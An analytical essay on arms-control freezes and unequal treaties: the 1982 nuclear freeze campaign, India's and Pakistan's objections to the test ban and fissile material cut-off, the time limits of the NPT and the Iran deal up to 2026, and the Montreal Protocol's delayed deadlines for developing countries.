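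A 1982 New York Times/CBS News poll found that 72 per cent favoured a freeze between the United States and the Soviet Union, but only 30 per cent favoured one that might leave the Soviet Union with somewhat more strength. If everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, nearly three in five supporters would have opposed a freeze on those terms. The question left "strength" undefined, and any freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet Union stronger by some measures and weaker by others. The dispute over force numbers was therefore politically decisive, even though few voters could have judged it.

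Congress was similarly ambivalent. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that put reductions first. On 4 May 1983 a new House passed a freeze by 278 to 149, but its opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would have barred negotiators from limiting American deterrent forces to levels below the Soviet ones. Another would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a specified time. The Senate rejected the Kennedy-Hatfield version in October by 58 votes to 40.

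### What the later reductions show

The two governments never agreed to the freeze, but they reduced their arsenals anyway. A 1987 treaty eliminated both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the 1991 START treaty required the Soviet Union to halve its heavy missiles. The administration had said that a freeze would make the Soviet advantage in both types of missile permanent.

The reductions show that Hatfield was wrong to think a halt had to come first. They also fit Burt's argument about incentives, because the Soviet Union gave up its missiles in Europe only after NATO had deployed some of its own. But between the deployment and the reductions, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power with a weak economy and quite different ideas about security. Nobody can tell whether an earlier Soviet leader would have given up as much under the same pressure, or whether Gorbachev would have done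 so after a freeze. The freeze campaign may also have contributed. In 1982 *U.S. News & World Report* credited it with helping persuade Reagan to soften his language and open talks.

The outcome is clearer evidence against the claim that a freeze would have made the Soviet advantages permanent. Those advantages depended on Soviet policy, which changed within a few years. It would have been reasonable in 1982 not to count on such a change, but a freeze with a time limit would not have depended on one.

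### The five tests

Both versions do well on free consent because neither superpower could force a limit on the other. The Interim Agreement also let either side withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake.

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT I as equals, but they left an important term undefined. The agreement forbade converting silos from light to heavy missiles, yet the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so the Americans announced their own. Forsberg's freeze would have needed many more definitions, particularly for aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and the campaign never produced an authoritative text.

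SALT I divided its burdens fairly enough, because each side kept an advantage the other lacked. The later freeze proposal would have stopped more known American programmes than Soviet ones, without compensation. Whether that was unfair depends on whether the American programmes were restoring a balance or upsetting one.

SALT I probably left the United States better off than no agreement would have, if the forecasts of Soviet submarine building were sound. The Soviet Union gained recognition of its higher missile numbers and limits on American missile defences. A freeze in 1982 would have prevented some of the growth in warheads before they peaked in 1986, and probably would have made both countries safer for a time. But Jackson and Warner reasonably argued that lower, equal levels would be better still, and the treaties of 1987 and 1991 suggest that something close to this was feasible within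 a decade.

Compliance would have been the hardest test for the later freeze, since the administration said nobody could verify a ban on producing warheads. Forsberg's supporters answered that under a complete halt any production would be a violation, and that a few hidden warheads would hardly matter beside 20,000 or more on each side. The SALT I freeze was hard to end on time. This interim five-year freeze expired in October 1977, before its replacement was ready, but both governments preferred it to having no limits and announced that they would keep observing it. After the Senate set SALT II aside, they informally avoided undercutting that treaty too.

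## Why India and Pakistan refused a test ban and a fissile material cut-off

Unlike the SALT I limits, which were visibly unequal, a ban on nuclear explosions or on making more material for bombs applies the same rule to every state. But like the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, it mainly restricts states that have not finished testing or producing. In effect, a test ban freezes each state's knowledge of weapons, and a production ban freezes its stock of material. India refused the test ban in 1996, and Pakistan has long blocked talks on the production ban. Neither country had joined the NPT.

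### What a test ban leaves unequal

India was an early supporter of a test ban. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing in 1954. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) reports that India was still enthusiastic in January 1994, when the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, began to draft the treaty.

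Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It allows computer simulation and subcritical tests, in which scientists compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Both methods are much more useful to a state that can check the results against records of real explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts more than 2,000 explosions worldwide, over half of them American. When the treaty talks ended in 1996, India had conducted one and Pakistan none.

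A state that has already run many tests also gains less from another. As a crude model, suppose the uncertainty in a weapon designer's predictions falls with the square root of the number of tests. A second test then reduces it by 29 per cent, and a 1,001st by only 0.05 per cent. Tests of different designs yield different information, so the real contrast is smaller. American scientists advised in 1995 that very small test explosions did little to keep the existing arsenal reliable, and President Bill Clinton then accepted a complete ban. France carried out its last six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. China held its last on 29 July 1996, six weeks before the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty.

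The ban did restrict the established powers too. John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, argued that maintaining old designs was far easier than developing new ones with confidence. He expected the ban to end or severely limit several projects, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. India could still build a simple bomb of the Hiroshima type under the ban, since that design hardly needs testing, but it stood to lose the chance to develop more advanced weapons like China's.

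### Ghose's objections

Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador to the Conference, thought the treaty's scope was too narrow. She warned that simulation based on old test data would produce a "fourth generation" of nuclear weapons. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reports that India wanted to drop the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover laboratory tests and simulation. Even very intrusive inspectors could hardly have detected a breach of this wider ban. India had asked for a verifiable treaty in 1993, but by March 1996 it argued that the limits of verification should not decide what the treaty banned.

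Her other main demand was that the nuclear powers commit themselves to eliminating their weapons within a "time-bound framework". In August 1996 she explained that India had not sought a rigid timetable, only a commitment that would lead to elimination "within a reasonable span of time". A non-aligned proposal that month did set dates, calling for a disarmament treaty by 2000, deep cuts by 2010 and no nuclear weapons by 2020. Holum had already answered the Indian demand by saying that making one goal hostage to another was "a sure way to fail at both".

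On 20 June Ghose announced that India would not sign, saying it could not accept limits on its capability while its neighbours continued their weapons programmes and other states refused to give theirs up. As recently as March, India had told the Conference that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security. An election in May had produced a weak minority government, and Mistry thinks domestic politics explains much of the harder line.

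### The rule that made India's signature necessary

Most treaties come into force once enough states have ratified them. India proposed that ratification by any 65 states should be enough for the test ban. Britain, Russia and China, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, insisted that every state able to test must ratify it first, because a ban that left one out might not last.

An early draft listed 37 states that would host certain monitoring facilities. India withdrew its own monitoring stations on 26 June, which would have taken it off the list. Two days later the chair of the talks replaced the list with one of 44 states that had nuclear reactors, including India. Ghose said that no sovereign country should lose its right of voluntary consent. The chair answered that the rule placed no obligation on a state that stayed out, and the United States assured India in writing that it did not read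 the rule as allowing sanctions.

The chair seems right about the law, but India still had a fair complaint. The rule made India responsible for whether everyone else's treaty came into force. In July, the negotiators also changed the text on inspections to satisfy China, after telling India that the text was final.

India blocked the treaty in Geneva in August. Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. India declared that it would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

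### How far India's objection was a matter of principle

RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, said India opposed the test ban only to keep its nuclear option. In *Statement re*, his speech to parliament as foreign minister, Gujral (1996) instead blamed the nuclear powers' wish "to retain their nuclear hegemony".

The bargain Ghose described had support in India. In a 1994 poll of the Indian elite, 33 per cent wanted an open nuclear arsenal and 57 per cent preferred the existing policy of neither building one nor giving up the option. Of the second group, 58 per cent, or about a third of everyone polled, would have given up the option in return for a commitment to nuclear disarmament by a fixed date, which India was demanding.

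But Colombia and Canada also criticized the treaty's weak language on disarmament, and they supported it anyway. Neither had a weapons programme to protect, which suggests that the complaint alone was not enough to make a state refuse. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said that India would have let the treaty go ahead without Indian participation if the rule for its entry into force had been different. India evidently cared more about staying outside the ban than about saving other countries from an unequal one.

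India's 1998 tests support Ledogar. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview* records five Indian explosions on 11 and 13 May and six by Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. Immediately after its tests, India offered to consider accepting parts of the test ban, and in September Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee promised to bring talks on joining to a successful conclusion. The nuclear powers had still not agreed to a date for disarmament, but India now had new test data. Like France and China, it became more willing to accept a ban once it had finished a round of tests.

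However, Vajpayee's party had come to power only in March 1998, and its decision to test broke with earlier policy. The governments that refused the treaty in 1996 had kept the option to test without using it. After the 1998 tests India declared a moratorium, which it has kept since, but it never signed the treaty. The American Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 removed much of the pressure to sign. India's restraint suggests that it objected less to stopping tests than to a binding promise to stop. On balance, the grievance was sincere but probably not the deciding reason for India's refusal in 1996. A disarmament commitment might well have won India over in 1995, but by the summer of 1996 it would probably have come too late.

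Pakistan had a simpler condition for accepting the test ban, which was that all eight nuclear-capable states ratify it, including India. Its delegate reasoned that if one country kept the right to test, nobody could expect its rivals to accept "a one-sided restraint".

### The gap in fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile materials. A ban on producing more for weapons would limit how many weapons a state could eventually build, but it would not affect existing stocks unless the treaty also covered them.

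*Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) set out the Conference's mandate to negotiate a treaty "banning the production" of fissile material for weapons. Some delegations thought this meant future production only, while others wanted to include past production. The report left the dispute open by noting that the mandate did not stop anyone from raising the issue. According to the Acronym Institute, supporters of a narrow mandate wanted to permanently end production by the five recognized nuclear powers and start some inspection in India, Israel and Pakistan.

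The estimates below, from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), are for the beginning of 2025. They include only material in weapons or available for them.

| State | Enriched uranium (tonnes) | Plutonium (tonnes) | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | Uranium ended 1988, plutonium 2010 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | Uranium ended 1992, plutonium 1988 |
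| France | 25 | 6 | Uranium ended 1996, plutonium 1992 |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | Uranium ended 1962, plutonium 1995 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | Uranium ended 1987, plutonium 1991 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 | 0.62 | Both continue |
| India | None | 0.73 | Plutonium continues |

The United States has more than 60 times as much of each material as Pakistan. None of the five would have to close a working weapons plant, although China is the only one that has not declared a moratorium on production. The five could also keep making warheads from their existing stocks. France has said it will reuse material from weapons it retired in the 1990s (IPFM, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, 2026).

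Pakistan is much more worried about India, and here the table is surprising. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure Pakistan has material for about 280 bombs and India for about 90. (Both can probably build more, since modern designs need less.)

Pakistan's complaint makes sense only if one counts India's civil plutonium. India has about 11 tonnes of it outside international inspection, intended as fuel for a new type of reactor. It is less suitable for weapons, but in principle India could use it to make nearly 1,400 bombs. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that Pakistan produces enough material for 14 to 27 warheads a year. Even at the higher rate, Pakistan would need about fifty years to produce enough for 1,400.

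### Pakistan's veto

The Conference agreed in August 1998 to open talks on the cut-off, but they lapsed within weeks. In 2009 it adopted a programme of work centred on the same treaty, but Pakistan has blocked the talks ever since by withholding its consent. Its ambassador Zamir Akram, quoted by Dawn, denied that one state was to blame, because the Conference had no consensus on disarmament or weapons in space either. This is a fair criticism of the other nuclear powers, but it does not explain why talks on fissile material should wait for agreement on those issues.

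In 2025 Pakistan told the General Assembly that a ban only on future production of fissile material would "perpetuate asymmetries" and be "cost-free" for the ban's main supporters. It put existing stocks at "thousands of tons", although the world total for all purposes is about 1,810 tonnes. Pakistan says it would accept a new mandate for a treaty that also deals with "asymmetries in existing stockpiles". It also objects to other countries' nuclear trade with India, which keeps large stocks outside inspection.

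The delay has been useful to Pakistan, which had one plutonium production reactor for weapons in 1998 and now has four. This gives reason to suspect that its argument about stocks is partly a cover for building up its own stock, though the gap it describes is real. Pakistan may also be misjudging its own interest. India's plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel have a nominal capacity of 350 tonnes of fuel a year, against 70 to 140 for Pakistan's. If India used that capacity for weapons, Pakistan would fall further behind every year without a cut-off.

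The other states could test Pakistan's sincerity by offering a treaty that put India's civil plutonium under inspection. If Pakistan still refused, its complaint about stocks would look like an excuse. But India would have to agree, and it has chosen to keep its reprocessing plants closed to inspectors.

### Where the two treaties stand in 2026

By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the test ban, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force had not. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India's signature would therefore no longer come close to bringing the treaty into force.

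There have been fewer than 12 nuclear explosions in the past thirty years. But the United States has accused China of a very small test in 2020, though the monitoring data from that year are inconclusive, and President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". If the test ban treaty were in force, inspectors could investigate such a charge on site.

Negotiations on the fissile material treaty have not restarted. Pakistan now says the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility". Pakistan took over the rotating presidency of the Conference in August 2026.

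### The five tests

Both bans respect free consent, since neither binds a state that refuses to join. The consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament arguably goes too far in protecting consent, because it lets one state stop all the others from even negotiating. Taking the test ban to the General Assembly was a reasonable way around this, because India remained free to stay out.

The test ban's procedure was less fair to India than to China. The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion, so exactly what it bans depends on an understanding among the five recognized nuclear powers. The Shannon mandate for cut-off talks is even vaguer, because it secured agreement to negotiate by leaving out the question that mattered most to Pakistan.

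Neither ban spreads its burdens evenly or compensates the states that would lose most. The test ban's burden is light for most countries, which had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. The cut-off is less fair, because it would require India and Pakistan to stop programmes that the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states have already finished. Unless it covered existing stocks or offered something in return, it would fail even a modest standard of fairness.

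The test ban probably leaves most states better off than no agreement, including India, which benefits from China's restraint without having signed. A cut-off would probably benefit Pakistan too if it covered India's civil plutonium. If it did not, whether Pakistan benefited would depend on what India meant to do with that plutonium.

None of the five is known to have carried out a full-scale test since 1996, so in that respect they have kept their promises. Their legal commitment is much weaker, since only Britain and France are still parties to the treaty. The United States and Russia both threatened in 2025 to resume testing.

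## Time limits in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal

The limits that India and Pakistan refused had no end date. A trailing state that cannot get better terms can ask for a sunset clause, which makes the unequal limit temporary. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme had a series of end dates.

### What an end date does for each side

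An end date limits how much a trailing state can lose from a freeze, which matters most when nobody knows how large the loss will be. Suppose a freeze reduces a state's growth by 5 units a year and brings security worth either 8 units a year or 1, with equal probability. The state expects to lose half a unit a year, so it should refuse a 25-year freeze. But if it can leave after five years should the benefit turn out to be low, it expects to lose 2.5 units in those five years and then has an even chance of gaining 3 units a year for another 20 years. Overall it expects to gain 27.5 units, so it should sign.

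In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models such choices formally. She argues that states unsure how an agreement will divide the gains can still cooperate if they can renegotiate after some experience of it. Renegotiation is worth less when outside events make that experience hard to interpret. In her example, a state that still couldn't tell after five years whether the benefit was 8 or 1 would gain nothing from the chance to leave. Her later article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested related predictions on a random sample of agreements. States chose fixed terms more often when they faced more uncertainty and disliked risk more, and less often when a fixed term was burdensome.

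A renewal date can also give the trailing state leverage if the leader wants the freeze to continue more than the trailing state does. The leader accepts this risk because the trailing state might not sign otherwise.

The main drawback of a time limit is that it gives both sides reason to prepare for its end. American officials made this point to an Italian diplomat during the NPT talks, calling it the "eight months pregnant" argument. The treaty would not prohibit every step towards a bomb, so a country could take all the permitted steps before the treaty expired. Its neighbours, unsure of its intentions, might then do the same.

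### Why the NPT had a 25-year term

The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of the treaty's extension, attributes the 25-year term to America's European allies, who worried about their security and economies. Italy's delegate, Caracciolo, warned against an "iron corset", and Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every party that had not given six months' notice.

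West Germany had a large civil nuclear industry and was developing fast breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the treaty's history, quotes West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, on the danger that inspectors would expose industrial secrets. Brandt also reported fears that the nuclear powers would use their military lead to monopolize the civil industry. West Germany also relied on American protection and could not know how long it would last.

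Switzerland also argued for a fixed term on the grounds that non-nuclear states could not be expected to wait indefinitely for the nuclear powers to disarm. Nigeria asked for an explicit right to leave if the treaty's disarmament aims were "being frustrated", but the negotiators refused.

Koremenos uses the NPT as her main case. Her model fits West Germany and Italy well, since they could learn only from experience how much inspections would burden them. It fits Switzerland and Nigeria less well, because they mainly wanted a way to put pressure on the nuclear powers.

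Under the compromise in Article X(2), a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty came into force and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period or for several. The article did not allow the conference to end the treaty, so it was weaker than an ordinary sunset clause. It also let a majority abolish the time limit for everyone, including states that had joined because of it. A state could still withdraw on three months' notice, but only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests.

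### The 1995 extension

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. The United States and its allies wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. George Bunn, an American lawyer who had helped negotiate the treaty, had suggested rolling 25-year periods instead. According to the Acronym Institute, South Africa promoted this idea before the conference but could not unite the non-aligned countries behind it, and came under pressure from the United States and its allies.

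At the conference, Indonesia and ten other countries proposed extending the treaty for fixed periods that would renew automatically unless a majority voted otherwise. Canada collected signatures for indefinite extension and had at least 90, more than half the parties, by the third week. That was enough to win a vote, but supporters thought a bare majority was too weak politically for a treaty that depends so much on voluntary cooperation.

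In the first week of the conference, South Africa had suggested principles and objectives to accompany an indefinite extension. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, combined these with a stronger review process. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) calls the result a package deal. The parties adopted the package without a vote, along with a resolution on the Middle East.

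| Promise in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Complete a test ban by 1996 | Kept on time, but the ban has never come into force |
| Begin talks on a fissile material cut-off at once and finish them early | Not kept |
| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | Kept in part; large American and Russian cuts, then a reversal |
| Require full inspections before supplying nuclear technology to new customers | Kept for most countries, but suppliers exempted India in 2008 |
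| Encourage more nuclear-weapon-free zones | Kept, in Africa, Southeast Asia and Central Asia |
| Hold a review conference every five years, with more preparation | Mostly kept, but the last three ended without agreement |
| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | Not achieved; a conference planned for 2012 never met |

The nuclear powers were best at keeping promises that required meetings or signatures and worst at keeping those that restricted their own programmes or their friends'. The parties disagree about what happens if the promises are not kept. Many argue that the treaty's extension depended on the other decisions, which the conference adopted first, while the nuclear powers and their allies treat each decision as independent.

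### Whether the non-nuclear states gave away their leverage

Critics say that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage over the five nuclear powers in return for promises nobody could enforce. Events in the months before the conference support this view, because the nuclear powers offered more at once than governments usually do without an approaching vote. The United States dropped its demand for an easy exit from the test ban after ten years. All five powers gave new assurances about not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, which the Acronym Institute lists among the concessions made ahead of the decision.

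But the threat behind this leverage was weak, because ending the treaty would have freed Brazil's and Egypt's neighbours to build bombs while leaving the five arsenals intact. Under the Indonesian proposal, the next decision would have come in 2020, and the treaty would have been renewed automatically unless a majority objected. A majority seems very unlikely to have voted to free their neighbours from the ban on building bombs.

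A short renewal, perhaps for five years and followed by another vote, would have been a more credible threat. It would have put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states without ending anyone's obligations, though each short term would have given nervous states more reason to prepare for the treaty's collapse. The non-nuclear states therefore gave up some useful leverage, but probably less than the critics suppose. Accepting promises with no stated consequence for breaking them may have been a worse mistake.

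### The Iran deal's end dates

Iran is a non-nuclear party to the NPT. After a 2002 disclosure that Iran had been secretly building an enrichment plant, the Security Council demanded that it stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. In July 2015 Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran put about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. In exchange, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

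This was a freeze on one state, set well below the level it had already reached. The main limits ended at different times:

| Limit | Length | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on trade in major conventional arms | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile technology | 8 years | October 2023 |
| UN procedure for restoring sanctions | 10 years | October 2025 |
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
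| Uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, with a stock of at most 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge components | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | Permanent | None |

Iran insisted on end dates because it claimed the same right to peaceful enrichment as other NPT members. A permanent limit would have put Iran alone in a separate class of non-nuclear state. Under the preliminary agreement of 2013, Iran's programme would eventually be treated like that of any other non-nuclear party. Iran also said it would need more fuel for future power reactors. In June 2015 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly rejected even restrictions of 10 to 12 years, but his negotiators accepted 15.

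### The dispute over the sunsets

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that Iran could become a nuclear danger just by waiting for the restrictions to expire. The expiry dates were also at the core of President Trump's complaint, according to Sanger and Pager in *US proposes 20-year ban on Iran's nuclear enrichment*. They write that all restrictions would have disappeared by 2030, but only the main limits on enrichment were due to end around then, and those ran into January 2031.

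The critics had a serious point about timing. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make the material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. But President Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that it might shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year. By then, years of trade and income would have made Iran better able to withstand new sanctions.

Defenders answered that the ban on weapons was permanent and that inspectors would keep watching the supply of uranium and centrifuge parts long after 2031. They thought 15 years of limits was a good result because bombing would probably delay Iran by only a few years. A future American president could still impose sanctions or use force. Their best argument was that Iran had never offered permanent limits, so the choice was between temporary limits and none.

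The defenders seem right about the choice available in 2015, but the deal had a gap that better drafting might have closed. Its limits ended on fixed dates whether or not anyone trusted Iran more by then. The one exception was that some sanctions would end after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Even without that finding, relief would still come after eight years. The critics might have accepted a condition that could delay relief as well as bring it forward, though Iran would have worried that inspectors under Western pressure would never make the finding.

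### How the deal broke down

Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. None of the end dates had arrived. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, hoping European governments could preserve the promised trade, then began to exceed them in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

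In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the United States joined in, and Iran stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed plants. Britain, France and Germany had until 18 October to use the UN procedure for restoring sanctions. Under that procedure, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block it with a veto. The three governments started it on 28 August. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides did not agree, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called this invalid and considered the UN resolution endorsing the deal to have expired on 18 October, as originally scheduled.

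Because the threat was about to lapse, the Europeans had to either use it or give it up just after Iran had been bombed, when Iran was least likely to make concessions. Without the deadline, they could have waited longer.

### The lengths proposed in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* reports that Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel planned reactors. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the talks. After a ceasefire began in April, debate shifted to how long a halt to enrichment should last.

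In Islamabad that month, the United States asked Iran to suspend enrichment for 20 years. Iran replied with a "single digit" number, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). Sanger and Pager report that Iran offered up to five years. They point out that a suspension, unlike a ban, would let Iran say it had kept its right to make nuclear fuel. By June the talks centred on about 15 years. Зеркало.az's *США и Иран обсуждают запрет на обогащение урана на 15 лет* (2026), citing The New York Times, puts Iran's earlier offer at 10 years.

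| Date in 2026 | American position | Iranian position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Permanent end to enrichment | Pause of up to 5 years, then enrichment for planned reactors |
| April | 20 years | Up to 5 years |
| May | "A real 20 years" | A suspension, but shorter than 20 years |
| June | About 15 years under discussion | 10 years, with about 15 under discussion |
| November | No deal needed | New proposal, details undisclosed |

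In May, Trump said that 20 years was enough but Iran's guarantees were not, using the phrase "a real 20 years" (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). The memorandum the US and Iran signed on 17 June required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived sanctions on its oil, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). It left the length of any halt to later talks, which soon stalled. In September, a Middle Eastern official told the Wall Street Journal that Iran also wanted an explicit assurance that Israel would not attack it after a deal, as relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks*.

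An Iranian official told Reuters on 5 November that Iran would discuss its new proposal only after the United States had met seven demands (*Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). A week later Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) adds that the IAEA still cannot inspect the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran is storing enriched uranium, and has seen regular traffic at the entrance.

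### Relying on dates

The NPT lost its time limit because a majority of its parties could remove it, and the Iran deal's end dates proved less important than an American election. Even opponents of the deal now focus on the change of president. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants Iran to give up enrichment permanently, calls January 2029 the "ultimate sunset" because Trump leaves office then and a successor might be less willing to use force. The change is a risk for Iran too, since it cannot know whether the next president will honour what this one signs.

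A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one side abandons a deal. A 15-year limit then lasts about 7.1 full years on average, and a 20-year limit about 7.9. The five extra years that the United States wanted would add only about nine months. Halving the annual risk to 5 per cent, while keeping the limit at 15 years, would add about three years. (The risk would not really be constant, and a longer limit might itself make Iran more likely to leave.)

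The negotiators may have spent too much effort on how long the limits would last and too little on what would keep both governments in the deal. An end date protects a trailing state from a freeze that lasts too long, but not from losing the trade it was promised after it has shipped out its uranium. Ending the 2015 deal early also worked out poorly for its critics. If everyone had complied, Iran would still be limited to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and the expiry they feared would be four years away. Bombing has since damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors no longer know where all its nuclear material is.

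### The five tests

The 1995 extension does fairly well on the test of free consent, since no party called for a vote, although American pressure influenced some of them. The Iran deal does badly because Iran signed to escape sanctions and under the threat of attack, and the test counts both against a freeze. The sanctions had some justification, because Iran had broken its inspection agreement, but Iran's consent was still far from free. Any halt Iran accepted now, after two bombing campaigns, would fail the test more clearly.

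The majority rule used to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 was fair in that every party had accepted it when joining. The Iran deal had unusually precise terms, and Iran helped write them. But its enforcement was lopsided, because any Western government in the deal could start the return of UN sanctions, while Iran had no comparable way to make the United States restore lost trade.

The 1995 decision made the NPT's unequal burdens permanent in exchange for political promises, which were poor compensation for states that had wanted disarmament. The Iran deal was a reasonable exchange as written. Although Iran accepted nearly all the limits, it received sanctions relief and a path back to the same treatment as other non-nuclear states.

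Extending the NPT indefinitely was almost certainly better for most members than letting it end, though a series of fixed terms might have been better still. The Iran deal benefited both sides while it lasted. Iran sold more oil, and the other parties had inspectors in its plants and would have had about a year's warning if Iran had tried to build a bomb.

The Iran deal's worst failure is over keeping promises. The United States stopped providing sanctions relief while Iran was complying, and Iran then broke the limits it had accepted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record since 1995 is mixed, but there too the non-nuclear states gave up the time limit immediately and are still waiting for much of what they were promised in return.

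## Later deadlines and funding for poorer states in ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, let poorer states meet each limit ten years later than richer ones. This helped them from the beginning, whereas a sunset clause helps a trailing state at the end of a freeze. The ozone layer is the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica.

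The treaty began as a freeze for industrial countries, which had to return to their 1986 levels of CFC production and consumption, then halve them by 1998-99. A country that had used a lot in 1986 could therefore go on using more than others.

### The allowance for developing countries

As originally worded, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year delay each step by ten years. In the meantime, its use could grow to 0.3 kilograms per person. This was a catch-up allowance, which lets a trailing state increase its use while the leader's is frozen. For China, with 1.1 billion people, the ceiling was 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s.

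Although the allowance was large in total, it was small per person. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that developed nations had less than a quarter of the world's population and used 88 per cent of CFCs, which works out at more than 20 times as much per person as in the rest of the world. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one developing country's complaint that the treaty held such countries 70 per cent below the level of developed ones. If that was right, developed countries used about 1 kilogram per person. Under the 1987 terms, they would have halved this to 0.5 kilograms and a developing country at its ceiling would have halved its use from 0.3 to 0.15, so the ratio between them would have stayed the same.

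The parties removed this inequality when they met in London in June 1990. Scientists had found that halving CFC production would not save the ozone layer, so the parties agreed to end production, by 2000 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Once no country may use CFCs, past use no longer entitles any country to a larger share.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing controlled substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and most would later have to refuse products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these bans by complying anyway, but only on the industrial countries' schedule, so a poor country that stayed out lost its ten-year delay. Duncan Brack writes that negotiators later disagreed about whether the main aim of the trade restrictions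 was to bring countries in or to stop production from moving to non-members.

### What India and China asked for

India and China refused to join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used few CFCs at the time, but they had over a third of the world's population and their use was growing fast. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to their allowances. India and China could therefore wreck the treaty by staying out, which gave them more leverage than most trailing states have.

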